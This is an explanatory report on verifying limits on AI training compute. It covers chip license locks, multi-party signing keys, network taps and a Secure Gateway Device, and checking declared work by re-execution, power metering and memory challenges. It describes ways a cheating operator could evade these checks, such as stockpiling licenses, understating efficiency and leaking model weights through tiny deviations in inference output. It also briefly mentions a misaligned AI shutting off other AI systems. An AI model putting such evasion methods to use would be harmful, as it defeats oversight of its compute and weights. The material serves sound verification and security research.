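Once the Verifier has that evidence, it can stop issuing licenses, but the chips keep running until their current ones expire. Suppose that every chip in the example cluster has just received a new license when this happens:

7 days × 3.46 × 10^24 operations a day ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations

30 days × 3.46 × 10^24 operations a day ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

With 7-day licenses the Prover can complete at most 24% of the limit after the cutoff. With 30-day licenses it can start a forbidden run on the day of the cutoff and still finish.

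However, the run will usually have started earlier, and the work already done counts toward finishing it. A run on the full cluster takes 29 days, so with 7-day licenses the Verifier has to stop issuing them by about day 22. That leaves about three weeks to detect the run, confirm the evidence and reach a decision, which is not long if the Verifier has to consult other governments.

These figures assume that the chips work at 40% of their theoretical speed. Even if the Prover reached full speed, it could perform 6 × 10^25 operations in seven days, still below the limit. If the chips' renewal dates were spread evenly, the average chip would have only half its license left. At 40% speed, the chips could then perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations before weekly licenses expired, or 5.2 × 10^25 before monthly ones did. A Prover planning to cheat would try to renew every license at once, so the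 Verifier should set the dates.

Stockpiling could undo the advantage of short licenses. If each chip has four unused 7-day licenses plus its current one, the cluster can run for 35 days and complete 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Petrie's firmware design permits spare licenses because without them a late renewal would interrupt legitimate work. He suggests that before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones. Licenses tied to a random number are harder to hoard, since each one requires a new request from the chip and the Verifier can see how much it has already granted.

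### Wrong refusals

A lock that stops forbidden work can also stop lawful work. The chips in the example cluster cost $3 billion. If they last three years, which O'Gara and colleagues take as a typical lifetime, each idle day wastes about $2.7 million.

Faults in the lock could stop an honest owner's chip. Petrie's design is hard to bypass because the chip needs all its blocks, but this also means that one faulty block can stop it. At 1,000 blocks per chip, the cluster needs 100 million checks for each round of renewals. If one check in 100 million wrongly failed and could not be repeated, the cluster would lose an average of one chip per round, and during training many other chips might have to wait for it. Petrie replies that chip designers know how to keep such faults rare, since modern chips already contain many standard circuits that have to work every time.

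Lost connections are another cause. Petrie would make each license last for days, so that operators have time to restore the link or send the data by satellite or on a storage device. But longer-lasting licenses don't help after a power cut, because the allowance in each block starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. A data center that lost both power and its outside connection would have to wait for new licenses before it could restart. In the firmware design, the owner could keep spare licenses for such emergencies, but this reintroduces the problem of stockpiling.

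Slowing the chips down might be better than stopping them. If the cluster dropped to a tenth of its speed when its licenses expired, a run of 10^26 operations from scratch would take 290 days. The owner could still keep some services going, and the Verifier would have time to correct a mistake. Slowing the chips would be less useful against a run that was nearly finished, since the last 3% would take only about nine days.

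### Who holds the keys

Whoever controls the key that signs licenses decides whether the Prover's chips run. O'Gara and colleagues warn that monitoring and control of AI chips could give a government too much power over companies and the public. They recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a backdoor to give agencies access to voice messages. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely used.

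Petrie would not let chip manufacturers decide whether to approve licenses, because they might approve them just to avoid bad publicity. He also mentions requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved group, so that a thief with one stolen key could not issue licenses alone. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse.

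These two safeguards can work against each other. In a licensing scheme, chips shut down when too few parties sign. If there are n keyholders and a license needs k signatures, n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by not signing. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, six must agree to a license, but four can cause a shutdown. If two rival states must both sign every license, either can shut down the other's data centers by withholding its signature.

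A third keyholder would help, because if any two of the three can sign, neither rival alone can license its own forbidden run or shut the other down. But whenever the rivals disagree, the third party decides, so both have to trust it. Lowering the number of required signatures makes a wrongful shutdown harder but a wrongful license easier. An agreement could also renew licenses automatically unless a set number of parties objected, though a party could break that promise by switching off its signing server.

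The keys would be an obvious target. An attacker who stole enough of them could license any chip, and one who destroyed every copy would leave the chips permanently disabled. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in different locations, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a single theft. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how to secure an off switch against attackers, including human hackers and a misaligned AI that shuts off other AI systems.

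Licenses that lapse offer some protection against hackers, because there is no "off" command to send. An attacker would have to block renewals until the licenses expired, which with weekly licenses usually gives the operator several days to respond. If the Verifier shortens the licenses to reduce the computing left after a cutoff, honest operators also have less time to deal with an attack.

### The dispute over kill switches

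In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In August Nvidia publicly rejected both backdoors and kill switches, arguing that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit.

Nvidia's objection is strongest against a hidden switch that someone can operate without the owner's knowledge. A license that the owner requests and loads is at least visible, and if it required several signatures, no single company or government could issue one alone. But this does not fully answer China's concern, because a Chinese buyer would still have to trust that the American designer had included only the lock it described. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished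 chips to look for unauthorized changes.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reject any switch, because customers may avoid chips that a foreign government can turn off. Petrie suggests manufacturers might benefit if they were allowed to sell locked chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. It is unclear whether those customers would want them.

US lawmakers have so far avoided requiring a switch on chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips' locations, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and leaves throttling to a later study. (The "kill switch" bill that James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, describes is about something else. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown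 of AI models that cost at least $100 million to train.)

Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, planned legislation to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper license. The bill he and seven other lawmakers introduced that May required location verification, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In November 2026 Infobae, citing an interview with MIT Technology Review, reported that Foster would propose a stricter bill the following year. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the license before connecting.

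The licensing bill is still a plan and is separate from the Chip Security Act. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach that act to the annual defense bill. Foster's plan, as reported, leaves open who would issue the licenses and how long they would last. His main concern is smuggling, which requires a license to confirm only that the chip's holder is authorized to have it. Such a check would not stop a company with valid licenses from starting an undeclared training run.

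## How network taps record a data center's traffic

To catch such a run without relying on the chips, the Verifier can record the data in the cables around them. A network tap is a device that copies this traffic. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep an exact record of what traders send. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* mentions 60 such devices at the German exchange in Frankfurt. An exchange can read what its taps record, but the Verifier of an AI data center would get only hashes of the traffic.

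### From a request to a hash

When a customer asks a model on the example cluster a question, the request enters the data center through a fiber link, where a tap copies it. The chips then generate a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token leaves through the same link in a small packet of data. The tap copies these packets along with other customers' replies, file transfers and engineers' commands, without distinguishing between them.

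The tap collects packets into groups of a fixed size and computes one hash for each group. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a group has 150 packets, and the model produces one reply of 120 tokens and another of 70. The first hash covers the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. The next hash covers the other 40 tokens and whatever follows them. The Prover keeps the plaintext and an index of which parts went into which hash.

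The hashes travel to the Verifier over a separate fiber. A splitter on that fiber gives the Prover a copy, so the Prover can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. In Cankaya's system overview, the tap sends no timestamps because their last digits could hide a message. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives.

Months later, the Verifier can pick a hash and challenge the Prover to produce the data behind it. The Prover looks up the two requests and submits them, with their replies, to a secure facility. The facility checks this data against the hash and can test whether the declared model would have given those replies.

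Both sides must agree beforehand on what goes into a hash. Each packet has a payload, which is its content, and headers, which contain delivery information such as addresses. Data centers rarely keep the headers, so the Prover could not reproduce a hash that included them. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, estimates that keeping them would roughly triple the storage required. Hashing only the payloads avoids the need to store headers.

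Small groups weaken privacy. If each hash covered one token, the Verifier could hash every token in a model's vocabulary of about 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip, working for a month, could recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens. Guessing becomes infeasible with 100 packets in each hash. But if one hash covered a month of traffic, the Prover would have to reproduce the whole month's work to answer a single challenge.

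### Fiber and copper

A passive tap on an optical fiber is a splitter, made by fusing two strands of glass so that a fixed share of the light goes to the recorder. It has no electronics, cannot alter the traffic and adds almost no delay. Manufacturers already sell passive taps, such as NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP*, for links of up to 400 gigabits a second.

The splitter dims the signal. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), and a loss of 3 dB halves the light. According to Corning, which makes optical fiber, the standard for one common 400-gigabit link allows transmitter power between −2.9 and 4.0 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) and requires receivers to work down to −5.9 dBm. Corning calculates a range of 9.9 dB from the strongest transmitter, but a Verifier who wants a tap on every link has to plan for the weakest one allowed, which leaves only 3 dB. By NEOX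 Networks' figures, a tap that diverts 30% of the light typically dims the live signal by about 2 dB. That would leave about 1 dB for losses in cables and connectors.

Cankaya therefore considers taps that divert only 5% or 10% of the light. A 10% tap weakens the live link by about half a decibel. Cankaya thinks single-mode fiber, the usual type for longer links, can tolerate this loss. However, the note cites measurements from Meta's data centers in which some links already received far less light than others. Across a large fleet, losing even half a decibel would noticeably raise the failure rate, and one brief interruption can disrupt a training job that depends on all its chips. A 5% tap weakens the link less, but its recorder has to read a signal with only 5% of the light.

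Many shorter links use multimode fiber, which is cheaper and has even less light to spare. A passive tap would not work on these links with standard cabling, so the Prover would have to replace the fiber and its transceivers, the modules that convert electrical signals to light and back.

Copper cables connect chips over distances of up to about five meters, mostly within a rack. Nobody can split a copper signal passively, so a device has to read it, copy it and send it on. One option is a redesigned network switch that copies some of its traffic. This would add no delay, but only the switch's manufacturer could build it. The other option is a retimer, a chip that cleans up a signal and re-sends it. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds per hop, and the next generation will probably add more. Retimer makers would also have to provide an extra output for the copy. Cankaya expects either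 approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

A retimer's 60-nanosecond delay can matter inside a cluster, where chips constantly wait for each other. Fetching data from another server's memory takes about one to two microseconds, according to Cankaya's system overview. Sending both the request and the answer through a retimer would add 120 nanoseconds, or 6–12%. The large back-end transfers that Khashab and colleagues describe last about 100 microseconds, so crossing one retimer would lengthen them by less than 0.1%. The slowdown therefore depends on how many short messages a job sends. The chips that need the quickest answers are connected by the copper links inside a rack.

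The delay hardly matters at the edge of the data center, because a language model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token, and even 10 milliseconds is about 170,000 times as long as one retimer hop. The Verifier can therefore use an active tap there, an inline device that receives each packet, holds it briefly and sends it on. This lets the tap remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing, which a splitter cannot do.

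An active tap can also fail and cut off everything behind it. Cankaya estimates that a pod (a group of servers that operators install as a unit) of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day from serving customers. So the tap has to be at least as reliable as the network it sits in, perhaps with spare hardware ready to take over.

### What each position reveals and costs

The closer a tap is to the chips, the more of the computation it can record. A tap between pods misses traffic that stays within one pod, and a tap between racks misses traffic that stays within one rack. Cankaya's note compares the main positions:

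| Position | What a tap there can record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data center's |
|---|---|---|
| Front end, at the building's edge | Requests, replies, training scripts, engineers' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Datasets and weights that the chips load, and models they save | 0.3–0.5% |
| Fiber between pods | Updates that chips exchange during training | About 0.2%, with sampling |
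| Fiber within a pod | Intermediate results of a model spread over several servers | Up to about 1.5%, with sampling |
| Copper within a rack | Exchanges among the most closely linked chips | No estimate |

These figures cover parts only. They leave out the physical security that would stop the Prover from running a cable around the tap.

For the front end, Cankaya starts with a pod that serves a language model at full capacity. Throughput figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek imply about 385,000 output tokens a second for 256 chips. Each token leaves in a wrapper of formatting that brings it to about 250 bytes:

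385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second

A data center with 200,000 chips would then send out about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic, and prices the hardware for 60 terabits a second. The hardware would consist of about 300 transceivers at $450 each and 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each, for a total of $885,000. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Colossus 1, an xAI data center of that size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01% to the cost. The example cluster is half as large, so its taps would cost about $440,000.

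The factor of 100 is a guess. Cankaya's system overview lists the real mix of traffic at a data center's edge as an open question, and a site that imports large datasets might have much more traffic than one that only serves text. But even if traffic were ten times higher than this estimate, the taps would cost only about 0.1% as much as the data center, so front-end taps are probably cheap.

Back-end traffic is far larger. The same pod has 512 switch ports for traffic to other pods, each running at 400 gigabits a second, for a total of 204.8 terabits a second. The example cluster has about 391 such pods, which gives the ten petabytes a second calculated earlier. The Verifier would need about 31 million 28-terabyte hard drives to record all of that for one day. They would cost about €15 billion at the €500 per drive that Cankaya and colleagues use.

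The Verifier therefore has to sample. In Cankaya's design, every fiber between pods has a passive splitter connected to an optical switch. The switch connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder. If the recorder takes 0.01% of the traffic, it has to handle about 20 gigabits a second, which one FPGA can do. The optical switch costs $10,000–15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. With the other parts, Cankaya estimates a total of about $25,000 a pod. That is about 0.2% of a pod's $12 million share of Colossus 1's price. At $12 million a pod, the example cluster would be a $4.7 billion data center, and its taps would cost about $10 million.

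The upper estimate of 1.5% applies where the fiber or transceivers do not suit passive taps. Replacing them throughout an existing cluster would cost about 1% of the data center's price, compared with 0.1% if the buyer had ordered suitable ones from the start.

Sampling works against a large training run because the run sends out updates continuously, and the Prover cannot predict which ones the tap will record. Suppose that a tenth of the pods are working on a forbidden run and the Verifier tests samples from random pods. The chance that at least one of 44 samples comes from the run is

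1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99

If the run used a hundredth of the pods, the Verifier would need about 460 samples for the same chance. This assumes a test can match each sample to the declared work. The samples are only long lists of numbers, so Cankaya would have the Prover label each transfer with the job and training step it belongs to.

The $25,000 does not include storage for the samples. The taps may have to keep the samples themselves rather than only their hashes, because repeating a computation often gives slightly different numbers, and any difference changes the hash. In the example cluster, 0.01% of the traffic is still a terabyte a second. A year of it would fill more than a million drives, costing about €560 million, over a tenth of the price of the data center. But a few hundred samples are enough to find even a fairly small run, so the Verifier could record much less, or delete the samples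 after testing them.

Storage traffic falls between these extremes, and Cankaya thinks a tap could hash all of it. The traffic comes in bursts. In DeepSeek's file system, for example, it peaks at about 40 gigabytes a second but averages about three. Several pods could therefore share recorders, provided the Prover avoids loading data onto every pod at once. Cankaya sizes the recorders for 12% of the network's capacity, about twice the average load. The parts cost $35,000–60,000 a pod, or 0.3–0.5%, though an appendix to the same note gives 0.6–0.75%. If the storage network has no suitable fiber, new transceivers would add about $40,000.

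### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues designed an active tap for the front end, called the Secure Gateway Device. It sits between the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic and the data center's internal network. All traffic in or out must pass through it or one of several such devices working in parallel. The device must prevent the Prover from slipping hidden messages past the Verifier and prevent the Verifier from learning the Prover's secrets.

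The device first overwrites packet header fields that can take almost any value without affecting delivery. These fields could otherwise carry a message that a hash of the payload would not show. Some can be set to zero, but others have to stay unpredictable, because an outsider who guessed them could hijack the connection. These need random numbers, and whoever supplied the numbers could hide a message in them.

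The two sides therefore generate the numbers together. Each side picks a number and gives the other a hash commitment to it. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit. Neither side can steer the result because each chose its number before seeing the other's. The device prepares these numbers in bulk and uses them in a fixed order, so they add no delay and both sides can check that it used the right ones. It also keeps a table of the original values, which takes about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right recipient.

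The device then holds packets briefly (10 milliseconds in one of the paper's examples) and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message. A customer would notice only a tiny constant delay.

A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the payloads. The hashes then pass through a second timing stage before they leave. The Prover controls this stage, so the processor cannot use the timing of the hashes to send the Verifier hidden information. One splitter gives the Prover a copy of every bit sent to the Verifier. Another lets the Verifier's processor check that the Prover's timing stage has not changed the hashes. Each side can check the other's hardware from outside, without having to trust a chip the other supplied.

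The paper also estimates how much data the two sides would have to store. It assumes a cluster of 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second, with each token in its own 200-byte packet and each packet hashed separately. A hash takes up 32 bytes. Over a year this gives:

2 × 10^8 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 packets

6.3 × 10^15 × 32 bytes ≈ 200 petabytes of hashes for the Verifier

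6.3 × 10^15 × 200 bytes ≈ 1,260 petabytes of plaintext for the Prover

The Prover would need 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is roughly 0.5% of the price of the example data center and about fifty times the cost of the front-end taps. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic. The Verifier would store only 1.3 petabytes if each hash covered 150 packets, and the Prover could save much space by compressing the text and leaving out the repetitive formatting.

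### What engineers have built

When the paper appeared in April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had simulated the device only in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while the cluster in their storage estimate sends out 320 gigabits a second, about 8,000 times as much. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a hardware demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time.

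Optimism about the separate components is reasonable. Researchers at Rice University have turned a programmable network switch into a device that scrubs headers and timing and can keep up with a 100-gigabit link. A mid-range FPGA can hash about 410 gigabits a second using an eighth of its circuits. But nobody has yet built the scrubber directly into an FPGA's circuits. Cankaya's system overview suggests a treaty would probably require this, since a reprogrammable switch is easier to subvert. Nobody has seriously tried to defeat the complete design, either.

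Back-end taps are more doubtful because nobody knows how well splitters would work on the fastest links. Cankaya calculates that at the signaling rate of current 400-gigabit links, a good receiver reading 10% of the light would have up to 2.7 dB to spare or fall up to 0.3 dB short, depending on the transmitter. At twice that rate, the recorder would probably need an amplifier, which would cost hundreds to thousands of dollars for each link it reads at one time.

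Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared tap technologies, focusing on signal loss, reliability and delay. According to Cankaya's system overview, the company is now investigating whether passive splitters work at these signaling rates under realistic conditions. The result will largely determine whether data centers can add storage and back-end taps quickly and at a reasonable price. If the splitters don't work, the Verifier may have to rely on the front end alone.

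### Encrypted links

A tap can record encrypted data, but the record is useful only if someone can decrypt it later. This is a small problem with ordinary encryption, because the Prover's servers hold the keys. The Prover can store the keys with its records and give them to the secure facility after the session ends.

Confidential computing is harder to deal with because it hides the encryption keys even from the machine's operator. If the hardware discards the keys after a session, neither the Prover nor the manufacturer can recover them, and the recorded data can never be read. A feature that helps on-chip verification can therefore make off-chip verification harder. This will matter more as rack-wide encryption like Nvidia's spreads. For now, Cankaya finds that most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks, and lists Google, Amazon and AMD among the companies whose chips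 do not encrypt chip-to-chip links.

One solution is to leave the tapped links unencrypted, but customers would then lose some protection against a dishonest operator. Cankaya argues that front-end taps would make any theft of their data detectable, since the stolen data would have to leave through a tap. That seems a weaker protection than encryption, because it would reveal a theft only afterwards, and only if the Verifier happened to challenge the right record. Alternatively, an active tap could take part in the encrypted connection, decrypting and re-encrypting the data, but this would be more complex and would probably slow the traffic.

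### Paths without a tap

A single untapped cable or hidden transmitter could make the front-end record incomplete. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone monitors the building to rule this out, and they leave the design of that monitoring to others. Cankaya's note adds that physically separating the networks for storage, computation and outside traffic would leave inspectors fewer paths to cover. Machines also give off unintended signals, such as radio waves, but Cankaya considers that these carry data too slowly to matter if the building has basic defenses.

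At the back end, much of the traffic may never reach a tap. Google connects more than 9,000 of its TPUs in one pod, using fibers that carry light in both directions at once and are especially hard to tap. Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside such a pod without any of its traffic passing through a tap. A pod of 9,000 chips as fast as the example cluster's would take about 320 days to perform 10^26 operations, and faster chips would take less time.

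Copper-connected racks are also growing, and Nvidia plans to follow its 72-GPU machine with a 576-GPU one. Cankaya expects a single larger rack to be able to train what now counts as a frontier model. That would require much faster chips than those in the example, because 576 of those would need almost 14 years to perform 10^26 operations. But taps cannot observe traffic inside a rack, which is already a problem when the rack trains smaller models or runs finished ones.

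### Results and computation

Even a complete front-end record would not show the computation. The example cluster could complete a forbidden run without sending out anything unusual if the training data were already inside. The Verifier would have its best chance of detecting the run when the Prover tried to move the trained model out of the cluster. A one-terabyte file would leave a long series of hashes that no declared work could explain.

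The Prover could try to hide the model in ordinary replies to customers. The same model can give slightly different outputs when it repeats a computation, so a check has to tolerate small deviations, and these leave some room for hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues put the room at about 0.1 bits per token under strict checking. This sounds negligible, but the example cluster can produce 200 million tokens a second:

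2 × 10^8 × 0.1 bits = 20 megabits a second

At that rate, the Prover could send out a terabyte in less than five days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster serves customers at full capacity and the Prover controls every reply. Even at a tenth of the rate, sending out the model would take less than seven weeks. The paper calls this by far the largest hidden channel that remains. Its best remedy is to make the model's output exactly repeatable, so that the check no longer has to tolerate any deviation. DeepSeek has released software that does this, reportedly with little loss of speed.

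Some results are also too small to stop. The Prover could keep the new model in the data center, use it for research and send out only the conclusions, which might fit on a page. It could get instructions in just as easily, because customers' requests can contain almost anything and the device does not rewrite them. Cankaya and colleagues accept that blocking every bit is probably futile, so they would combine the front-end tap with back-end taps and with checks on whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running.

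## How recorded evidence is tested against declared work

The hashes from a network tap become useful only when the Verifier compares the data behind them with the work that the Prover declared. The Verifier can do this by running a sample of the work again (re-execution). It can also check whether the declared work adds up to all the computing the chips could have done in that time (compute accounting), and whether their memory holds anything undeclared (memory challenges). The precision of off-chip verification depends on how large the errors in these tests are.

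### Drawing a sample

Re-running everything would take a second cluster as large as the first, so the Verifier picks records at random. If it checks a share s of all records, and k records are forbidden, the chance of picking at least one forbidden record is

1 − (1 − s)^k

With one record in 10,000 checked and 50,000 forbidden records, this comes to

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

(In the formula given earlier for hash commitments, k was the number of checks.)

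Fifty thousand records may represent very little work. Cankaya's system overview assumes that 200,000 GPUs serving a small model would answer 17 billion requests a day. The example cluster has half as many GPUs, so it would answer 50,000 requests in about half a second, or in 50 seconds if the model were a hundred times larger. Checking one request in 10,000 would take the computing power of ten of the cluster's 100,000 chips.

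The check would probably need fewer than ten chips. A model writes its reply one token at a time, but the Verifier already has the finished reply, so it can get the model's predictions for every position in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times, which would reduce the number of chips to two or three.

Detecting large violations takes far fewer checks. In a year, the example cluster performs about 1.26 × 10^27 operations, so a forbidden run of 10^26 is about 8% of its work. Suppose the Prover spreads the run over the year and declares it as service to customers. If every record covers the same amount of computing, about 8% of the records are false, and 37 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

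Testing a sample of records works only if the Prover cannot predict which ones the Verifier will pick, and if false records reliably fail the test. For training, the Verifier would re-run a stretch between two saved versions of the weights, much as in Shavit's scheme. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool such partial re-runs is an open problem.

### Why honest results differ

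AI chips store numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together), which changes from moment to moment with customer demand.

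The differences are tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which studied models that turn text into lists of numbers, found that repeated runs were identical but that changing the batch size shifted results by about 10^−7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−4 in 16-bit arithmetic. When a language model's two best candidates for the next token are almost tied, such a shift can swap their order and change the rest of the reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, set to always choose the likeliest token, produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs on the same input.

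Models usually choose among the likely tokens at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the Prover records the seed, the Verifier can repeat the random choices. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens then match, and that where they differ, usually only two or three tokens were possible. Their method measures how far each token scores below the one the Verifier would have chosen, then averages these gaps over many tokens.

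The method was tested on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. If a provider secretly stored the weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, the method detected this almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A subtler change, to the precision of the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the provider also recorded a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights.

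Differences in hardware made the test weaker. The standard version of the method could reliably detect a slight increase in the largest model's randomness setting when the Verifier's hardware and software matched the provider's, but not when the honest runs used for comparison came from more than one type of GPU. A Verifier who distrusts the Prover's brand of chip may therefore have to accept a less precise test.

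### How much can hide in the differences

These deviations are the main hidden channel remaining at a front-end tap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of check to a server that tries to leak its model through these deviations. On a 30-billion-weight model, the check cut the data that could leak undetected to under 0.5%, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

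It is hard to detect cheating without also raising alarms over honest variation. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) re-ran honest replies from four models. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41–87% of replies contained at least one difference. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine suspicious tokens over time. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token that the earlier rule classed as dangerous, nearly every honest series of 250 replies triggered it.

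The paper's own method adds up evidence over many replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1% if the honest traffic used to calibrate it is representative. It caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where honest differences are also common. At about 0.026 hidden bits per token, the method caught this attacker on one model after a median of 85 replies. On another model, it failed to catch the attacker within 250 replies, even at 0.03 bits per token.

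At 0.03 bits per token, the example cluster could leak a terabyte in about 15 days at full capacity. However, the method can keep running beyond 250 replies and might still detect the leak in time.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Repeating the computation exactly would close this channel. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible because most of the variation is not random. He ran models from several developers on Nvidia GPUs with unmodified software, and the results were identical to the last bit whenever the conditions were the same, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions came from a few routines in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

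For inference without such routines, the Prover needs to record five things:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights
3. how it divided the model among chips
4. the software versions
5. the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it usually takes one number per step.

The Verifier does not even need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. In one test on a component of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. Imitating a GPU is slow, but sampling keeps the cost down. Take 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token:

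2 × 10^11 operations per token × 3,200 × 6,000 tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations

One chip from the example cluster could do this in under three hours. Cankaya estimates that the same work would take about three large server processors a full day, or at least thirty processors if they also had to imitate the rounding.

Rounding errors can help the Verifier detect a forbidden request. If the Prover adds one to a batch, the batch size changes, which often changes the rounding in the other replies. Software that gives the same result for every batch size, like DeepSeek's, makes re-execution easier but removes this clue. The clue is also not fully reliable. In Cankaya's tests, batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens.

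The experiments covered only inference on Nvidia chips. Training uses more routines whose order of operations can vary, although fixed-order versions exist. *Verde* (2025) combines fixed-order arithmetic with a referee. Several trainers run the same job, and if their results differ, the referee works out who was dishonest. This works only if at least one trainer is honest. A state could order all its own companies to give the same false answer, so in a treaty at least one trainer would have to come from outside that state.

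### Turning electricity into operations

Re-execution can reveal a false record, but not a computation that left no record. To find such computations, Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the chips' activity from outside with power meters or other analog sensors. The Verifier uses the readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed, then subtracts the declared work, which it can check by re-execution. Any remaining operations are unexplained.

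By the rough figure used earlier for satellite detection, 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, the example cluster draws about 100 megawatts. At 40% of theoretical speed, this gives:

10^8 joules a second ÷ 4 × 10^19 operations a second = 2.5 × 10^−12 joules per operation

The cluster uses about 876 gigawatt-hours a year, and a forbidden run of 10^26 operations would use about 69 of them. If the Verifier's estimate of the year's computing is off by 2%, about 2.5 × 10^25 operations can go unexplained, a quarter of the limit. If it is off by 8%, the whole run can go unexplained. These error rates are illustrative, not measured.

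Converting electricity into operations is likely to introduce more error than the meter does, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws power. Suppose the Verifier assumes that the chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed, but the Prover's engineers get them to 43.2% with the same electricity. The Prover then does 8% more computing than the Verifier estimates, which is enough for the forbidden run. A Prover might therefore pretend that its software is less efficient than it is. Baker and colleagues consider it an open research problem to estimate the best speed a given job can reach on a given cluster and how much power the job should draw.

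Taking more readings reduces only random errors. If each daily estimate were off by a random 8%, the errors would largely cancel out over a year, leaving about 0.4%. A wrong assumption about efficiency doesn't cancel out because it pushes every estimate in the same direction, and a cheat would try to create this kind of error. At 2% each, four clusters like the example could together hide 10^26 operations in a year.

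Other data could narrow the estimate. Cankaya's system overview suggests simulating how busy the chips' memory and arithmetic circuits should have been, and comparing the result with the number of tokens or training updates they produced. It also describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, in which an AI system used readings of power, temperature, memory use, utilization and clock speed to distinguish training from inference and judge the size of the model. But readings such as utilization normally come from the chip itself, so a Verifier who distrusts the chip would have fewer readings to use.

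### Filling the memory

The Prover needs somewhere to keep a secret model while training it. In a memory challenge, the Verifier fills a machine's memory with its own random data, which the Prover can neither compress nor regenerate from a short formula. It then asks for pieces from random positions and times the answers. If the Prover has kept its secret model in memory, some of the Verifier's data must be somewhere else, and fetching it takes longer. Cankaya's system overview gives these approximate times:

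| Where the data are | Time to read them |
|---|---|
| Memory in the same server | 0.07–0.2 microseconds |
| Memory in another server | 1–2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3–6 microseconds |

A well-tuned network card adds random timing variation of up to a few tenths of a microsecond, so a timing device right at the challenged server's link should be able to detect the delay from another server. Cankaya knows of no one who has demonstrated this over a network.

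In most early experiments, the timing device sat very close to the memory. Memory-printing checked whether data were in a device's working memory or in its slower flash storage. The check's designers preferred to run it from the device's SIM card because timing over the network varied too much. SAGE timed a GPU from a protected area of the processor in the same machine. Amodo Design has begun testing memory wipes specifically for AI verification, but Cankaya describes this as early-stage work.

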